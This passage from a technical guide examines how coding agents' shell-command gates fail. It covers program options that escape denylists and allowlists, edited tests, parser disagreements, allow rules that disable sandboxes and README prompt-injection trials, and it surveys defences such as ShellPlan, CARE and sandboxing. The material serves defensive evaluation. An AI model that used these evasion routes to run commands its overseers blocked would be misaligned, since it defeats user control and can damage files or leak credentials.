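|---|---|---|
| Many programs can do the same thing | the author has to think of each one | no |
| A familiar program has an option that writes files or starts another program | the rule covers the program, whatever its options | no, although it separates the options from other text |
| A permitted program runs a file that the agent may have edited | the command doesn't contain the file's contents | no |
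| Variables, links and configuration take effect at run time | their values are mostly outside the text | only for values set on the same line |
| The checker and the shell read one text differently | the rule judges a command that the shell won't run | yes, in part |

### Many programs for one job

A denylist names programs, but its author usually wants to prevent an effect, such as deleting a file or revealing a password. An ordinary Linux installation has many programs that can do either. Some are made for that purpose, and others do it as part of another task, since a program has to read a file before it can copy or compress it. In *One Goal, Many Commands*, Chen and Lin (2026) collected 1,709 denylists from public projects. They found that 69.0 to 98.6 percent of the lists meant to block a given operation, depending on the operation, missed at least one command that performs it.

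Extending the list is of limited help because each newly installed package can add more programs, and many of the programs missing from the list have everyday uses that the team wants to keep. The rule author must then either leave a gap or block ordinary work.

A default of `ask`, as in the Rego policy for parsed commands, limits the damage because a person still decides on most of the commands the list misses.

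### One program with several effects

Allowlists have a different problem, because a program that seems harmless may have an option that isn't. Both of these commands start `find`, which searches a folder:

```sh
find build -type f -name "*.tmp"
find build -type f -name "*.tmp" -delete
```

One `find` command can list the temporary files in a build folder, and another can delete them. A rule that allows `find` with any arguments permits both. The mistake is assuming that `find` only searches. The checker parses the second command the same way the shell does, and `find` works as its manual describes.

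Claude Code normally runs `find` without a permission prompt because it classes the command as read-only, but it prompts the user if the command includes an action that deletes files, writes them or runs other programs. A wildcard allow rule for `find` doesn't turn off this prompt, but a user can approve one such command in advance with a rule for its exact text, as long as the text contains no `*`. The check covers these actions because someone at Anthropic knew about them and added them.

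A Rego author can do something similar by listing the options that are safe:

```rego
find_options := {"-name", "-type", "-size"}

harmless(arg) if not startswith(arg, "-")
harmless(arg) if arg in find_options

permitted(cmd) if {
    plain(cmd)
    cmd.program == "find"
    every arg in cmd.args {
        harmless(arg)
    }
}
```

When added to the policy for parsed commands, this rule allows the first command and leaves the second for the user to decide, because `-delete` isn't on the list of allowed actions. A list of forbidden actions would give the same results here, but it would allow any action its author forgot to include.

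The rule depends on all of `find`'s actions beginning with a hyphen. Other programs follow other conventions, and some take the name of an output file as an ordinary argument. Each program therefore needs its own rule, written by someone who has read its manual.

### Eight agents tested against Bash

*ParseGap*, published in November 2026, measured how often these gaps occur in existing agents. Its test program gives each command to an agent's unmodified checker and also runs it in Bash, in a container without network access. Monitors record which programs start and which files change. A case counts as a violation only if the checker allows the command and its effects in Bash break the policy, so malformed commands that do nothing are not counted.

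The main policy was read-only. It permitted 18 programs for inspecting files and the system, six git subcommands, and limited use of `find` and one text-editing program. It prohibited making any lasting change to a file or starting any other program.

The study sorts violations by where the check and the execution diverge:

| Boundary | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Parsing | the checker and Bash divide the text into different commands or words |
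| Program behaviour | they agree on the commands, but an argument, assignment or redirection causes a prohibited effect |
| Sandboxing | an approved command runs with weaker limits than the user configured |

The next table gives results for three sets of commands. The first has 405 prohibited commands written with different combinations of shell grammar. The second has 55 harmful uses of permitted programs, taken from the programs' manuals, and 18 of these start another program. The third has 161 harmless commands that a read-only policy should approve.

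| Agent | Grammar cases allowed | Harmful uses allowed, of 55 | Harmless commands not approved, of 161 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Code | 54.6% | 47 | 3 |
| Cline | 44.0% | 44 | 0 |
| Roo Code | 55.8% | 41 | 4 |
| Gemini CLI | 4.0% | 41 | 6 |
| OpenCode | 3.7% | 41 | 4 |
| Codex | 3.0% | 39 | 37 |
| Mistral Vibe | 1.5% | 20 | 28 |
| Continue | 3.7% | 9 | 18 |

(Cline's zero comes from a looser check, which also allowed 219 of 316 commands that weren't read-only.)

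Every checker allowed some of the 55 harmful uses, ranging from 9 to 47. Five agents did well on grammar, allowing 4 percent or less, but three of them still allowed at least 39 of the harmful uses. Codex is the clearest example, since its strict syntax limits left 37 harmless commands without approval but did little against harmful uses, most of which consist of plain words.

Checks on individual programs helped more but were incomplete. Mistral Vibe has 15 handwritten checks and still allowed 20 cases. The same study proposes ShellPlan, a gate that runs the parsed command itself. An early version allowed 32 of the 55 cases before it had rules for each program's arguments, so correct parsing alone leaves most of these cases unblocked.

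The study chose harmful cases, so these percentages aren't rates for everyday use. They also don't cover Claude Code or its handling of `find`. The study left out closed-source tools whose terms forbid automated benchmarking.

The sandboxing violations came from Codex. On its own, its read-only sandbox prevented lasting file changes in all 55 cases. But an allow rule in Codex also lets a command run outside the sandbox, and with the read-only policy's allow rules, 39 of the 55 commands ran outside it. A user who has chosen a read-only sandbox may not expect a rule for an inspection program to switch it off, because the rule looks like a way to avoid approval prompts and its text doesn't mention the sandbox.

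### Files that the agent can edit

What interpreters, build tools and test runners do depends on their input files, so even an exact-match rule for `npm test` doesn't determine what the command will do. Formal's engineering blog post *allowlisting bash commands* uses Go tests as an example. A unit test can run any program, so an agent that may edit files and run tests without approval can in effect run anything. The same is true of code generators that a build starts automatically.

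A rule that checks each tool call separately can correctly allow both an edit to a source file inside the project and the team's approved test command. The risk comes from combining the two, which a rule about a single tool call can't express.

A hook could add a field that shows whether any test or build file has changed since a person last reviewed it. The policy could then return `ask` for `npm test` whenever the field is true. But an agent that fixes a bug usually edits a test and then runs it several times, so the prompt would appear in almost every task, and people would soon approve it without reading the changes.

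Test runs also have side effects when nobody is attacking. *ParseGap* replayed commands from 60 recorded agent runs on real software projects, under a policy that permitted a test runner but no changes to files. ShellPlan allowed 398 commands, of which 44, all test runs, had effects that the policy prohibited. Codex, Roo Code and Gemini CLI each allowed roughly 400 commands, with 46 to 48 violations. A team can't call a policy that permits a test runner read-only, however carefully it has written the other rules.

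### What takes effect only at run time

A checker can use more information if it inspects the machine as well as the command text. Jing (2026) tested such a gate in *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know*. Before applying its rules, the gate expands wildcards, follows symbolic links (files that point to other files) to their targets, and computes a fingerprint of a program's contents if the command gives the program's path.

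The gate splits a line into actions and checks each one independently, so if one action changes where the shell looks for programs, the check on the next action doesn't account for the change. The fingerprint reveals a renamed copy of a program, but a rule can use it only if somebody maintains a list of known programs. The gate's rules are about files, but a network request may involve no file at all, and Jing warns that an action without a file target isn't necessarily harmless.

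Verdicts based on the file system can also change when the file system does, even if the rules and commands stay the same. The gate normally gave the right verdict on all 61 commands in a fixed test set, but in one run it wrongly allowed two. An earlier experiment had altered the test disk, so the gate could no longer detect that two paths led to the same file.

Claude Code's file rules are cautious about links. An allow rule applies only if both the link and its target match, whereas a deny rule applies if either does. When one of Claude Code's own file tools opens an approved file, it confirms that the path still leads to the location the permission check examined. Claude Code can't do this for shell commands, because the program opens its files itself after the check has finished, and a path may have changed by then.

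Configuration files are harder still, because they can name programs to run. Git is the usual example, since a repository's settings can make a command that only displays information run another program. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* sets four conditions for treating a git status or log command as read-only. The command must not redirect git to another folder or configuration, share a line with a change of folder, or follow a command that creates git's own files. A checker can test these three conditions from the text, but it has to inspect the disk for the fourth, which is that the folder and its parents contain no unverified repository data.

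Some programs start without a tool call. *ParseGap* reports that one agent ran git at startup to get the repository's status, before the model had proposed anything. A program named in the repository's configuration then ran outside the sandbox. Even perfect command rules would not have stopped it, because the permission check runs only when the model makes a tool call.

### Two readings of the same text

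Better parsing does help when the checker and the shell parse the same text differently. *ParseGap* traced the failures in the eight agents it studied to 17 causes, seven of which were parser disagreements. One was a fault in tree-sitter-bash, which Mistral Vibe and Gemini CLI use. For certain input, the parser returned one permitted command where Bash ran two. The second command never reached the deny rules, so better rules could not have stopped it.

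The grammar results suggest that a proper parser makes such disagreements rarer. But the parser has its own bugs, and these affect every agent that uses it.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* argues that approving a command requires reading it exactly, while refusing one should catch anything that might be dangerous, so the same reading can't serve for both. The proposed design uses a strict reader, which accepts only a small grammar, to approve commands, and a permissive reader to find anything that a deny rule might cover. This leads to more questions about odd but harmless commands. The Rego policy for parsed commands does a simple version of this, since its deny rules use even a partial parse and its allow rule requires a complete one.

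The proposal includes a test for the strict reader in which a program inserts every kind of space and control character at every word boundary in each approved command. No variant may move from `ask` to `allow`. The author's own agent software doesn't yet meet this requirement.

An agent that passes one set of tests can still have other gaps. In a survey by the security company Adversa AI, reported in SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026), only Continue blocked every command tried. But in *ParseGap*, Continue allowed nine of the 55 harmful uses, which involve no disagreement about the text.

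*ParseGap* counts 171 public security advisories about flaws in command approval between July 2025 and October 2026. Of these, 58 concern ten mainstream agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, and the other 113 concern OpenClaw, an open-source agent with the same kind of check. These counts are better evidence that the problem persists than that one agent is safer than another, because projects differ in how many researchers examine them and how readily they publish advisories. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) examined three of OpenClaw's flaws and concluded that the remedy is "not a larger denylist" but a check that interprets the command as the shell will.

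Advisories continue to appear in clusters. Cornelißen (2026), in *Coding-Agenten*, describes five published over four days in October 2026. In each, what the agent checked differed from what ran. At least two had nothing to do with shell grammar, because the agent connected to or started tool servers named in a project that the user had only opened. Updates fixed four of the five products. The fifth, Roo Code, has been discontinued, so its users can only switch to another agent.

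### What the rules still stop

Despite these gaps, a rule can still stop a command written in its usual form. *ParseGap* also ran the eight agents with two language models, and all 56 control trials turned out as expected, including 36 in which a rule or sandbox was supposed to stop a plainly written command. When commands were prepared to exploit a gap, the prohibited effect occurred in 56 of the 66 trials in which the user had configured restrictions.

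Most of these trials gave the agent the command directly in the prompt, so they show that an attack can succeed but not how often. A smaller set put the instructions in a project's README file, which is closer to a real prompt injection. In those trials, the two agents tested carried out the harmful command nine out of nine times with one model and three out of nine with the other.

Codex, Roo Code and Gemini CLI allowed more than 70 percent of the harmful uses in the prepared set, but they made few mistakes on ordinary work, where nobody was trying to get past their checks. In the replay of 60 recorded runs under the read-only policy, each wrongly allowed four commands out of about 350, or about 1 percent, not counting harmless updates to git's index. All four were in-place edits by the same program, and a single deny rule would have stopped them. OpenCode wrongly allowed 64 of 542, mostly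 because it let commands write files through redirections.

Jing's gate gives a similar result on a smaller scale. Of 65 prepared scripts, 25 had prohibited effects without the gate and none did with it, and all eight harmless scripts still ran. However, the same person wrote the rules and the tests, and Jing acknowledges that both may miss the same cases.

These findings fit Anthropic's position that a deny rule isn't a security boundary around a program. It works far better against honest mistakes than against commands written to evade it.

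Teams should also be careful when they remove approval prompts, because a broad `ask` rule may be hiding an unnoticed gap. Jing's gate originally sent every action without a file target to a person for review. A seemingly safe exception for programs that only print text moved a command that deletes a whole folder from `ask` to `allow`. The gate had failed to find the folder's name in the command, and the general rule had been hiding that failure. Jing found the problem by rerunning the full set of test commands after the change.

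## How can an approved command be kept to what was approved?

In most coding agents, approving a command doesn't settle what will run, because the shell parses the original text again after the check. *ParseGap* describes this design formally. For a command text `s`, it amounts to:

```text
commands = parse(s)
verdict  = rules(commands)
if verdict is "allow": run shell(s) within limits(s)
```

The rules apply to `commands`, but the shell receives `s`, and nothing in the design ensures that the two parsers agree. The sandbox settings, `limits(s)` in the last line, can depend on the command, so an approval can also loosen them.

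A hook that can modify commands can make parser disagreement much less dangerous. If the checker's parser found only literal words and simple operators, the hook can rebuild the command from the parsed form, with every word in single quotes. `npm test && git status` becomes `'npm' 'test' && 'git' 'status'`. The shell still parses this text, but a command that the checker's parser missed never reaches the shell as a command. The method doesn't work for variables or wildcards, because quoting them changes their meaning.

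### Running the plan instead of the text

ShellPlan, the gate proposed in *ParseGap*, removes the second parse altogether. It compiles the text into a plan, checks the plan and runs the plan itself. Take `wc -l *.md | sort -n`, which counts the lines in each Markdown file and sorts the counts:

1. ShellPlan compiles the text into two commands joined by a pipe, with `*.md` recorded as a wildcard.
2. It checks that the policy permits `wc` and `sort`, and that `-l` and `-n` are among the options it accepts for them.
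3. It replaces the wildcard with the names of matching files and checks the complete list of arguments again.
4. It starts both programs with `execve`, the system call that takes a program's path and a list of arguments.

`execve` doesn't interpret quotes or operators, so `&&` inside an argument is literal text. The repeated check in step 3 catches file names that `wc` would treat as options because they begin with a hyphen.

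A plan can contain simple commands joined by `;`, `&&`, `||` and pipes, as well as variables, wildcards and redirections. Each substitution becomes a smaller plan inside the larger one. This is more than Codex's splitter accepts. The program name has to be a literal word. If a command uses any other syntax, such as a loop, ShellPlan doesn't run it, but returns a reason code and leaves the decision to the user.

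The lists of permitted forms cover 20 programs, including git with six read-only subcommands. For each program, ShellPlan records the accepted options, which of them take a value, and how many file names may follow. One inspection program writes its output to a second file name if given one, so ShellPlan accepts only one file name for it. Because ShellPlan accepts only listed options, an option that the list's author forgot leads to a question rather than an unwanted write.

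Before starting git, ShellPlan also reads the repository's settings, which can name programs to run. It continues only if each setting is on a list of harmless ones.

### Two theorems and what they assume

The researchers prove two theorems about a formal model of ShellPlan. The single-interpretation theorem covers both outcomes of the check. If ShellPlan can't compile a command or the policy doesn't accept the plan, none of the commands run and ShellPlan opens none of their redirection targets. If the policy accepts a plan *P*, then

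processes that ShellPlan starts directly ⊆ commands in *P* ∪ fixed read-only probes

The probes are small checks, such as the one that reads git's settings. No part of the original text goes to a shell.

The effect-containment theorem also covers what the programs do after they start. It applies if every program in the plan is one of the 20 with a list of permitted forms. In that case, the only processes that run are the planned commands, the probes, and any helpers named in trusted configuration. The helpers may write files of their own. Otherwise, the only files written are permitted redirection targets, temporary files from `sort`, and git's index, which `git status` may refresh.

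This theorem depends on two assumptions:

- The environment, the programs and the configuration outside the project are trustworthy. An attacker controls only the project's files and other text the agent reads.
- Each program behaves as its list implies. With the accepted options, it writes no other files, starts no unexpected programs and parses its options the way ShellPlan does.

Much of the security depends on the second assumption, which is about real software that the proof doesn't examine. The researchers tested it on 1,213 options and found no disagreement about whether an option takes the next word as its value, though an earlier round had found nine disagreements. They also ran git 765 times with the accepted settings, and it never started an unexpected program. These results hold for particular versions, so a team would have to repeat the tests after upgrading its tools.

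The proofs don't rule out mistakes in ShellPlan's code either. Audits of two earlier versions found 14 causes of security flaws, including ways to reach files outside the project through links. An audit of the final version found one more, which let a command write to git's metadata through a specially prepared folder of links. The threat model doesn't cover reading, so an accepted command may print a password file. The effect-containment theorem doesn't cover test runners and npm because they run the project's own code.

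### Attacks stopped and work lost

Six attack collections contained 4,174 commands that had a prohibited effect in Bash, and ShellPlan allowed none of them. A gate that refused every command would score the same, so ShellPlan's results on harmless commands matter as much. Of the 161 read-only commands used to test the eight agents' checkers, ShellPlan left 12 unapproved, fewer than Continue, Mistral Vibe or Codex. It allowed none of 316 commands that weren't read-only.

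In a separate test, ten models worked as agents on nine attack tasks and ten benign ones, with four different arrangements for checking commands:

| Gate | Attacks that succeeded, of 90 | Benign tasks completed, of 100 | Median delay per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 93 | none |
| Roo Code's checker | 56 | 84 | 2.11 ms |
| A language model as judge | 6 | 87 | 6,062 ms |
| ShellPlan | 0 | 74 | 1.28 ms |

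None of the 90 attempts succeeded, but that result is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 4 percent. The same researchers designed both the gate and the attacks.

The 19 extra failures on benign tasks came mostly from smaller models. The six frontier models completed 56 of 60 benign tasks with ShellPlan and all 60 without a gate, while the four smaller models completed 18 of 40 with ShellPlan and 33 without. Nobody was available to approve commands, so when ShellPlan didn't accept one, the model had to find another way. The stronger models were better at this and usually rewrote the command. The total also overstates the effect on ordinary work, because four of the ten benign tasks deliberately involved syntax that ShellPlan doesn't support. On the other six, the models completed 49 of 60 runs with ShellPlan and 53 without.

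In recorded runs on real projects, the share of read-only steps that ShellPlan accepted depended on the agent's habits. In 48 runs from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug fixes, it accepted 343 of 456 (75.2 percent), slightly more than Codex's checker. In 12 runs by the agent OpenHands, it accepted none of 108, because every command began by changing to the project folder with `cd`. ShellPlan doesn't track folder changes, which affect every later command on the line. Across both sets, `cd` and an unsupported line-numbering program caused 198 of the 221 refusals. Both gaps look fixable, but without support for `cd`, the gate would be useless with some agents.

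A replacement for the shell also has to produce the same output as the shell. It did so for all 343 commands that the researchers compared in the bug-fixing runs. In a larger collection, they found this exception:

```sh
echo "hello world" | echo test=$(cat)
```

Bash prints `test=hello world`, but ShellPlan prints `test=` because it gives `cat` no input. The command is harmless, but an agent that relied on ShellPlan's output could draw a wrong conclusion about the project.

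Developers can't adopt ShellPlan yet. The researchers plan to release the code after a 90-day disclosure period that began on 22 November 2026.

### Changes between the check and the run

Even with a single parse, a file can change after the check and before the program opens it. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, treats this as a general class of flaw. One example is a Claude Code bug, fixed in version 1.0.111, that could let a project's code run before the user agreed to trust the project.

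ShellPlan reduces this risk for redirections by checking again when it opens the file. It follows the path one folder at a time, refuses symbolic links, and examines the opened file before emptying it. The researchers tested this for 1,000 rounds while another program kept replacing a folder with a link to a location outside the project. No write landed outside the project, but 741 rounds ended in errors that ShellPlan's code didn't handle. These errors are safe but would be annoying in daily use.

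When a person has to approve a command, the gap between checking it and running it can last minutes. Jing's gate handles this with a single-use credential tied to the full list of arguments, the identity of the files involved and a fingerprint of their contents. If the agent changes an argument after the approval or tries to reuse the approval, the request fails. This approval is much narrower than a saved rule that allows every command beginning with the same two words.

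### What a sandbox adds

A sandbox applies while the program runs, so it doesn't matter how the agent wrote the command or whether the checker misread it. The limits also apply to any processes that the program starts. The defaults differ between agents, as Anthropic and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describe:

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Active by default | no | yes |
| Where commands can write | the project and a temporary folder, except settings files and git hooks | the project and temporary folders, except `.git` and Codex's own settings |
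| Network access | only hosts that the user or a setting has approved | none |

Suppose a team allows `npm test`, and the agent has edited the tests. Inside either sandbox, a test gets an error if it tries to change a file in the user's home folder or contact an unapproved server. The sandbox therefore covers test runners, which ShellPlan's effect-containment theorem leaves out.

File and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* points out that a program with open network access could send out the user's SSH keys. A program that can write anywhere could alter the system to regain network access.

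Sandboxing also reduces permission prompts, because the agent software can run a sandboxed command without asking. Anthropic reports 84 percent fewer prompts in its internal use. The figure doesn't measure safety, but people are more likely to read a prompt if they see only a few each day.

Claude Code's default sandbox settings leave gaps that a team should close. Sandboxed commands can read most files on the machine, including those containing passwords, unless a setting blocks those files. If the sandbox can't start, for example because a package is missing, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed. Setting `failIfUnavailable` to true makes Claude Code exit instead.

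The sandbox covers only shell commands. Hooks run outside it, so a policy hook can still reach OPA. Claude Code also stops sandboxed commands from changing its settings files and hook folder, which makes it harder for the agent to remove the hook. Rego files elsewhere in the project don't get this protection automatically, but a `denyWrite` entry can add it.

### What a sandbox can't express

The operating system controls access to files and network connections, but many rules about agents concern what a permitted connection or file is used for:

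| What the team wants | Why the sandbox can't distinguish the cases | What can |
|---|---|---|
| Push to the agent's branch, never to `main` | both pushes go to the same server | a git proxy, or the git server |
| Install packages but not publish them | both use the same registry | withholding the publishing token |
| Edit project files but not delete them all | both are changes in a writable folder | command rules, with backups in case they fail |

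The choice is coarse for local commits. Codex's sandbox makes `.git` read-only, which blocks all commits. Claude Code's sandbox allows git to write there, so the agent can commit to any branch. Neither sandbox limits commits to branches beginning with `agent/`, as the Rego rule does.

The data that distinguishes an approved git push from an unapproved one travels inside an encrypted connection. Claude Code's network filter checks the host name and normally doesn't inspect the contents. Claude Code on the web, which runs the agent in the cloud, therefore sends git traffic through a separate proxy. According to Anthropic, the proxy verifies that the agent is pushing only to the configured branch, then adds the real login credential, which the sandbox never contains. Because the proxy checks the push itself, the rule holds however the command is written.

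Withholding a credential can similarly block publishing. Claude Code can remove the variable that holds an npm token before each sandboxed command. If the token isn't available anywhere else, `npm publish` fails however the command is written, but installing public packages still works.

To test how much protection a policy loses when only the operating system enforces it, Jing reran the 65 test scripts under AppArmor, a Linux system for restricting programs, with a profile based on the gate's policy. AppArmor allowed eight of the 25 harmful effects that the gate had stopped, partly because permission to write in a folder includes permission to destroy its contents. The experiment is small, but Rashidi reviewed 39 papers and found that researchers almost never compare isolation and access rules on the same benchmark.

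Command rules remain useful inside a sandbox. In Claude Code, a deny rule still blocks a sandboxed command, and an ask rule for `git push` still causes a prompt. A general ask rule for all shell commands usually doesn't cause one, because the sandbox replaces that prompt.

### Approval should leave the sandbox on

In OpenAI's Codex, an allow rule also takes the command out of the sandbox, because some routine commands can't work inside it. For example, a program that displays GitHub pull requests needs network access, which the default settings block.

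But the sandbox matters most when a command does more than its name suggests, which is also when an allow rule is mistaken. If approval also turns off the sandbox, one mistake removes both protections. In the formula at the start of this section, `limits(s)` should be the same for every `s`, whatever verdict the rules return. ShellPlan follows this principle by never changing the sandbox settings.

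OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that a sizable minority of its own staff using Codex allowed every command beginning with `python`. An agent can write any program in Python and then run it with such a command. The rule would be careless but tolerable inside a sandbox, since without one it lets the agent do nearly everything the user can do.

Claude Code has a milder version of the same link. An approved command starts inside the sandbox, but if it fails there, the model can request a second attempt outside. Anthropic says that an allow rule matching the command also approves this retry, so the user sees no prompt. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false turns retries off. A team that uses the simple hook shown earlier, which passes the whole tool call to OPA, can also refuse them in Rego:

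```rego
deny contains "This command has to stay in the sandbox" if {
    input.tool_input.dangerouslyDisableSandbox == true
}
```

An ordinary call doesn't set the parameter, so the rule doesn't fire.

When an approved command needs more access, a team can usually grant only that access by adding one host to the network list or one folder to the writable paths. The other limits stay in force. Codex also supports lists of permitted hosts once the user has turned on network access and its proxy.

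A few programs, such as Docker, don't work in Claude Code's sandbox. The user can exclude them by name, but should pair the exclusion with an ask rule. Excluding a script is especially risky if the script is in the project, because the agent can edit it before running it.

### Narrow tools in place of a shell

A team can also avoid shell text for its most sensitive actions. It can give the agent a tool that does one thing and takes separate arguments, such as a `push_branch` tool whose only argument is a branch name. A tool server, a small program that offers tools to the agent, receives the name and runs git itself:

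```python
subprocess.run([
    "git", "push", "origin",
    f"refs/heads/{branch}:refs/heads/{branch}",
])
```

Python passes this list directly to git without a shell. The agent has no argument for `--force`, and the program always pushes a branch to the branch of the same name. If the server is called `repo`, Claude Code names the tool `mcp__repo__push_branch`. A hook that covers only this server's tools can then use a short policy:

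```rego
package agent.tools

default verdict := "deny"

verdict := "allow" if {
    input.tool_name == "mcp__repo__push_branch"
    regex.match(`^agent/[a-z0-9-]+$`, input.tool_input.branch)
}
```

A regular expression is safe here because it describes one complete value with a simple format. The policy needs no parser or list of git's options. The tool still has to protect itself from the repository's configuration, for instance by pushing from a separate copy that the agent can't edit.

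Parts of a system can still handle a request inconsistently when it arrives as separate fields. Jing's gate can receive typed actions instead of command text, but at one stage two parts of the system assigned different roles to the same field, so the same request got opposite verdicts depending on which part had sent it. Still, a handful of fields is much easier to test than the grammar of a shell.

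A narrow tool adds little if the agent can do the same thing through its shell. In Claude Code, a deny rule for `Bash` removes the shell tool, which suits an agent that only reviews code or updates documentation. Without a shell, an agent that fixes bugs would need separate tools for building, testing, searching and many other tasks, and each new project might require more.

*ParseGap* tested a compromise in an unmodified copy of Codex. The researchers turned off Codex's shell and gave the model a single tool, `run_command`, which passed each command to ShellPlan. Five harmful commands that had succeeded in the normal shell under a read-only policy failed with this tool, and the permitted control command still ran. The tool ran outside Codex's sandbox, under a separate account with few privileges. Claude Code doesn't sandbox tool servers either, so a team that moves commands into such a tool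 has to confine the server separately.

For most development work, a team can use a sandboxed shell for building, testing and searching, and narrow tools for pushing and publishing. Only the tools have the credentials for those actions, so a shell command that a rule wrongly allows still can't publish a package or push to a branch that requires a login.

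## Who should decide the commands that no rule settles?

Nobody can list in advance every command an agent may need, so some commands will match neither an allow rule nor a deny rule. *ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) blocks calls that match its blacklist, allows those that match its whitelist, and treats all others as ambiguous. It holds an ambiguous call until the user answers, and blocks it if no answer comes in time.

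Adding rules would leave fewer ambiguous commands, but the right verdict can also depend on facts outside the command. If a user asks an agent to clear out old test results, the command that deletes a colleague's files may look just like the one that deletes the user's own. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), a benchmark, tests guardrails on this difficulty and gives each scenario four authorization contexts.

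### What a 93 percent approval rate shows

Most agents have asked the user to approve or reject these commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 percent of permission prompts. By August 2026 the rate was 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

At a 97 percent approval rate, a user answers about 33 prompts for each refusal, so nearly all the interruptions change nothing. But a careful user would also approve 97 percent if 97 of every 100 proposed commands were harmless, so the rate doesn't show that the approvals were mistakes. Only a test with commands that users should refuse can show whether they review each command or approve it by habit.

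Anthropic paid for a test in which 1,053 professional testers approved or refused commands during coding sessions. In each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This decline is good evidence of approval fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts because there are so many. The overall refusal rate is less certain, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and so had little to lose, and because Anthropic published the result to support replacing manual approval.

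People do better when they can see what they are approving. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant. Those who had to approve every action refused about 60 percent of the actions that went beyond the task. The studies are too different to compare directly, but Yan used only 18 prompts, each describing an action in plain language. A shell command can be far less informative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains.

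Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily review its actions as carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security incidents approved actions this way more often than those who didn't.

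Users tired of prompts can also change the policy. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports a small study in which 13 of 16 people said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts. In Claude Code, the equivalent answer dismisses the prompt but also saves a lasting rule.

Writing `ask` into a policy can postpone a decision without improving it. Some of Yan's participants could set a standing rule for each type of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They approved 67 percent of the overreaching actions that those rules sent back to them, compared with 40 percent among people who had no rules and saw every action. That comparison was exploratory, but it is a good reason for a team to use `deny` for actions it already knows it would reject.

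### CARE: fixed rules first, a model for the doubtful cases

CARE, the checker that Liu and colleagues published in July 2026, sends very few commands to a language model and none to a person. It first normalizes the command by removing wrappers, simplifying quotes and decoding some kinds of disguised text, all without running anything. It then parses the result with bashlex and collects four kinds of evidence, each scored from 0 to 1:

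| Evidence | What CARE scores | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | the program's risk class, from 0 for `ls` to 1 for programs that erase disks | 0.3 |
| Paths | the most sensitive path, with writing usually scored higher than reading | 0.3 |
| Patterns | the strongest match among 139 known risky patterns | 0.3 |
| Structure | the riskiest construct in the syntax tree, such as piping text into a shell | 0.1 |

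CARE multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results. It allows a command if the total is below 0.15, denies it if the total is 0.35 or above, and marks it as a warning if the total is in between.

Take `rm -rf /var/log/*`, which deletes the system's log files. Liu and colleagues score a disguised version of this command at 0.95 for meaning, 1.00 for paths and 1.00 for patterns. The plain version has no risky structure, so its total is

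0.3 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 1.00 + 0.3 × 1.00 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.885

and CARE denies it. (Their table of path scores gives 0.70 for writing to the log folder, which would lower the total to 0.795 without changing the verdict.)

Each kind of evidence contributes at most 0.30 to the total, so no single kind can bring it to 0.35, but one kind can still cause a warning, which CARE may then turn into a denial. An unknown program scores 0.35 for meaning, which adds only 0.105 to the total, so CARE allows it if nothing else looks suspicious, whereas the Rego policy for parsed commands would return "ask". Lowering the first threshold to 0.10 makes CARE catch 97 percent of dangerous commands instead of 76 percent, but it then blocks 23 percent of harmless ones.

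CARE denies most commands that produce warnings without calling the model, for instance when a command touches a file that holds secrets. In the main test, 117 of 549 commands produced warnings, and CARE sent only 23 of those to the model. The model receives the command, its score and the rules it matched, and labels the command "safe" or "dangerous". It labeled three commands safe, all ordinary file transfers between machines. Liu and colleagues work through one such transfer, which scored 0.345, just below the threshold for denial.

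#### Detection and remaining harm

The main measure in the evaluation is F1, which combines precision, the share of blocked commands that were dangerous, with recall, the share of dangerous commands that were blocked:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The test had 220 dangerous commands and 329 harmless ones. CARE blocked 167 of the dangerous commands and three harmless ones, so its precision was 98.2 percent and its recall 75.9 percent.

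| Checker | F1 | Dangerous commands blocked | Harmless commands blocked | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARE | 85.64% | 75.91% | 0.91% | 2.32 ms |
| CARE without the model | 84.99% | 75.91% | 1.82% | 0.34 ms |
| A model judging every command | 73.09% | 67.27% | 11.25% | 45.90 ms |
| Best of the other static rule sets | 72.62% | 57.27% | 0.30% | 0.02 ms |

Nearly all of CARE's advantage comes from the static evidence, since the model changed only three verdicts. Despite its high F1, CARE let through 53 dangerous commands. In real use, where harmful commands are rare, false alarms would make up a larger share of refusals. Liu and colleagues calculate that if 1 percent of 10,000 commands were dangerous, CARE would stop 76, miss 24 and block about 90 harmless ones.

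A second test ran commands in a container. A language model wrote 600 commands in response to harmful requests, and Liu and colleagues counted those that passed the checker and then ran successfully:

| Checker | Harmful commands that ran |
|---|---|
| None | 74.83% |
| Best of the other static rule sets | 55.50% |
| CARE | 52.50% |
| CARE without the model | 37.33% |

Here the model made CARE clearly worse. Without the model, CARE blocks every command that triggers a warning, so adding the model can only turn refusals into approvals. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model was too lenient because it had also written the attack commands. A different judge might do better, but they didn't test one.

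CARE also never sees the user's request. It can recognize a dangerous deletion, but it can't tell whether the user asked for that deletion.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode adds the user's request to the decision. The permission prompts described so far belong to Claude Code's Manual mode. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, interactive terminal sessions now start in auto mode unless a setting says otherwise. A second model, called the classifier, then reviews actions in place of the user:

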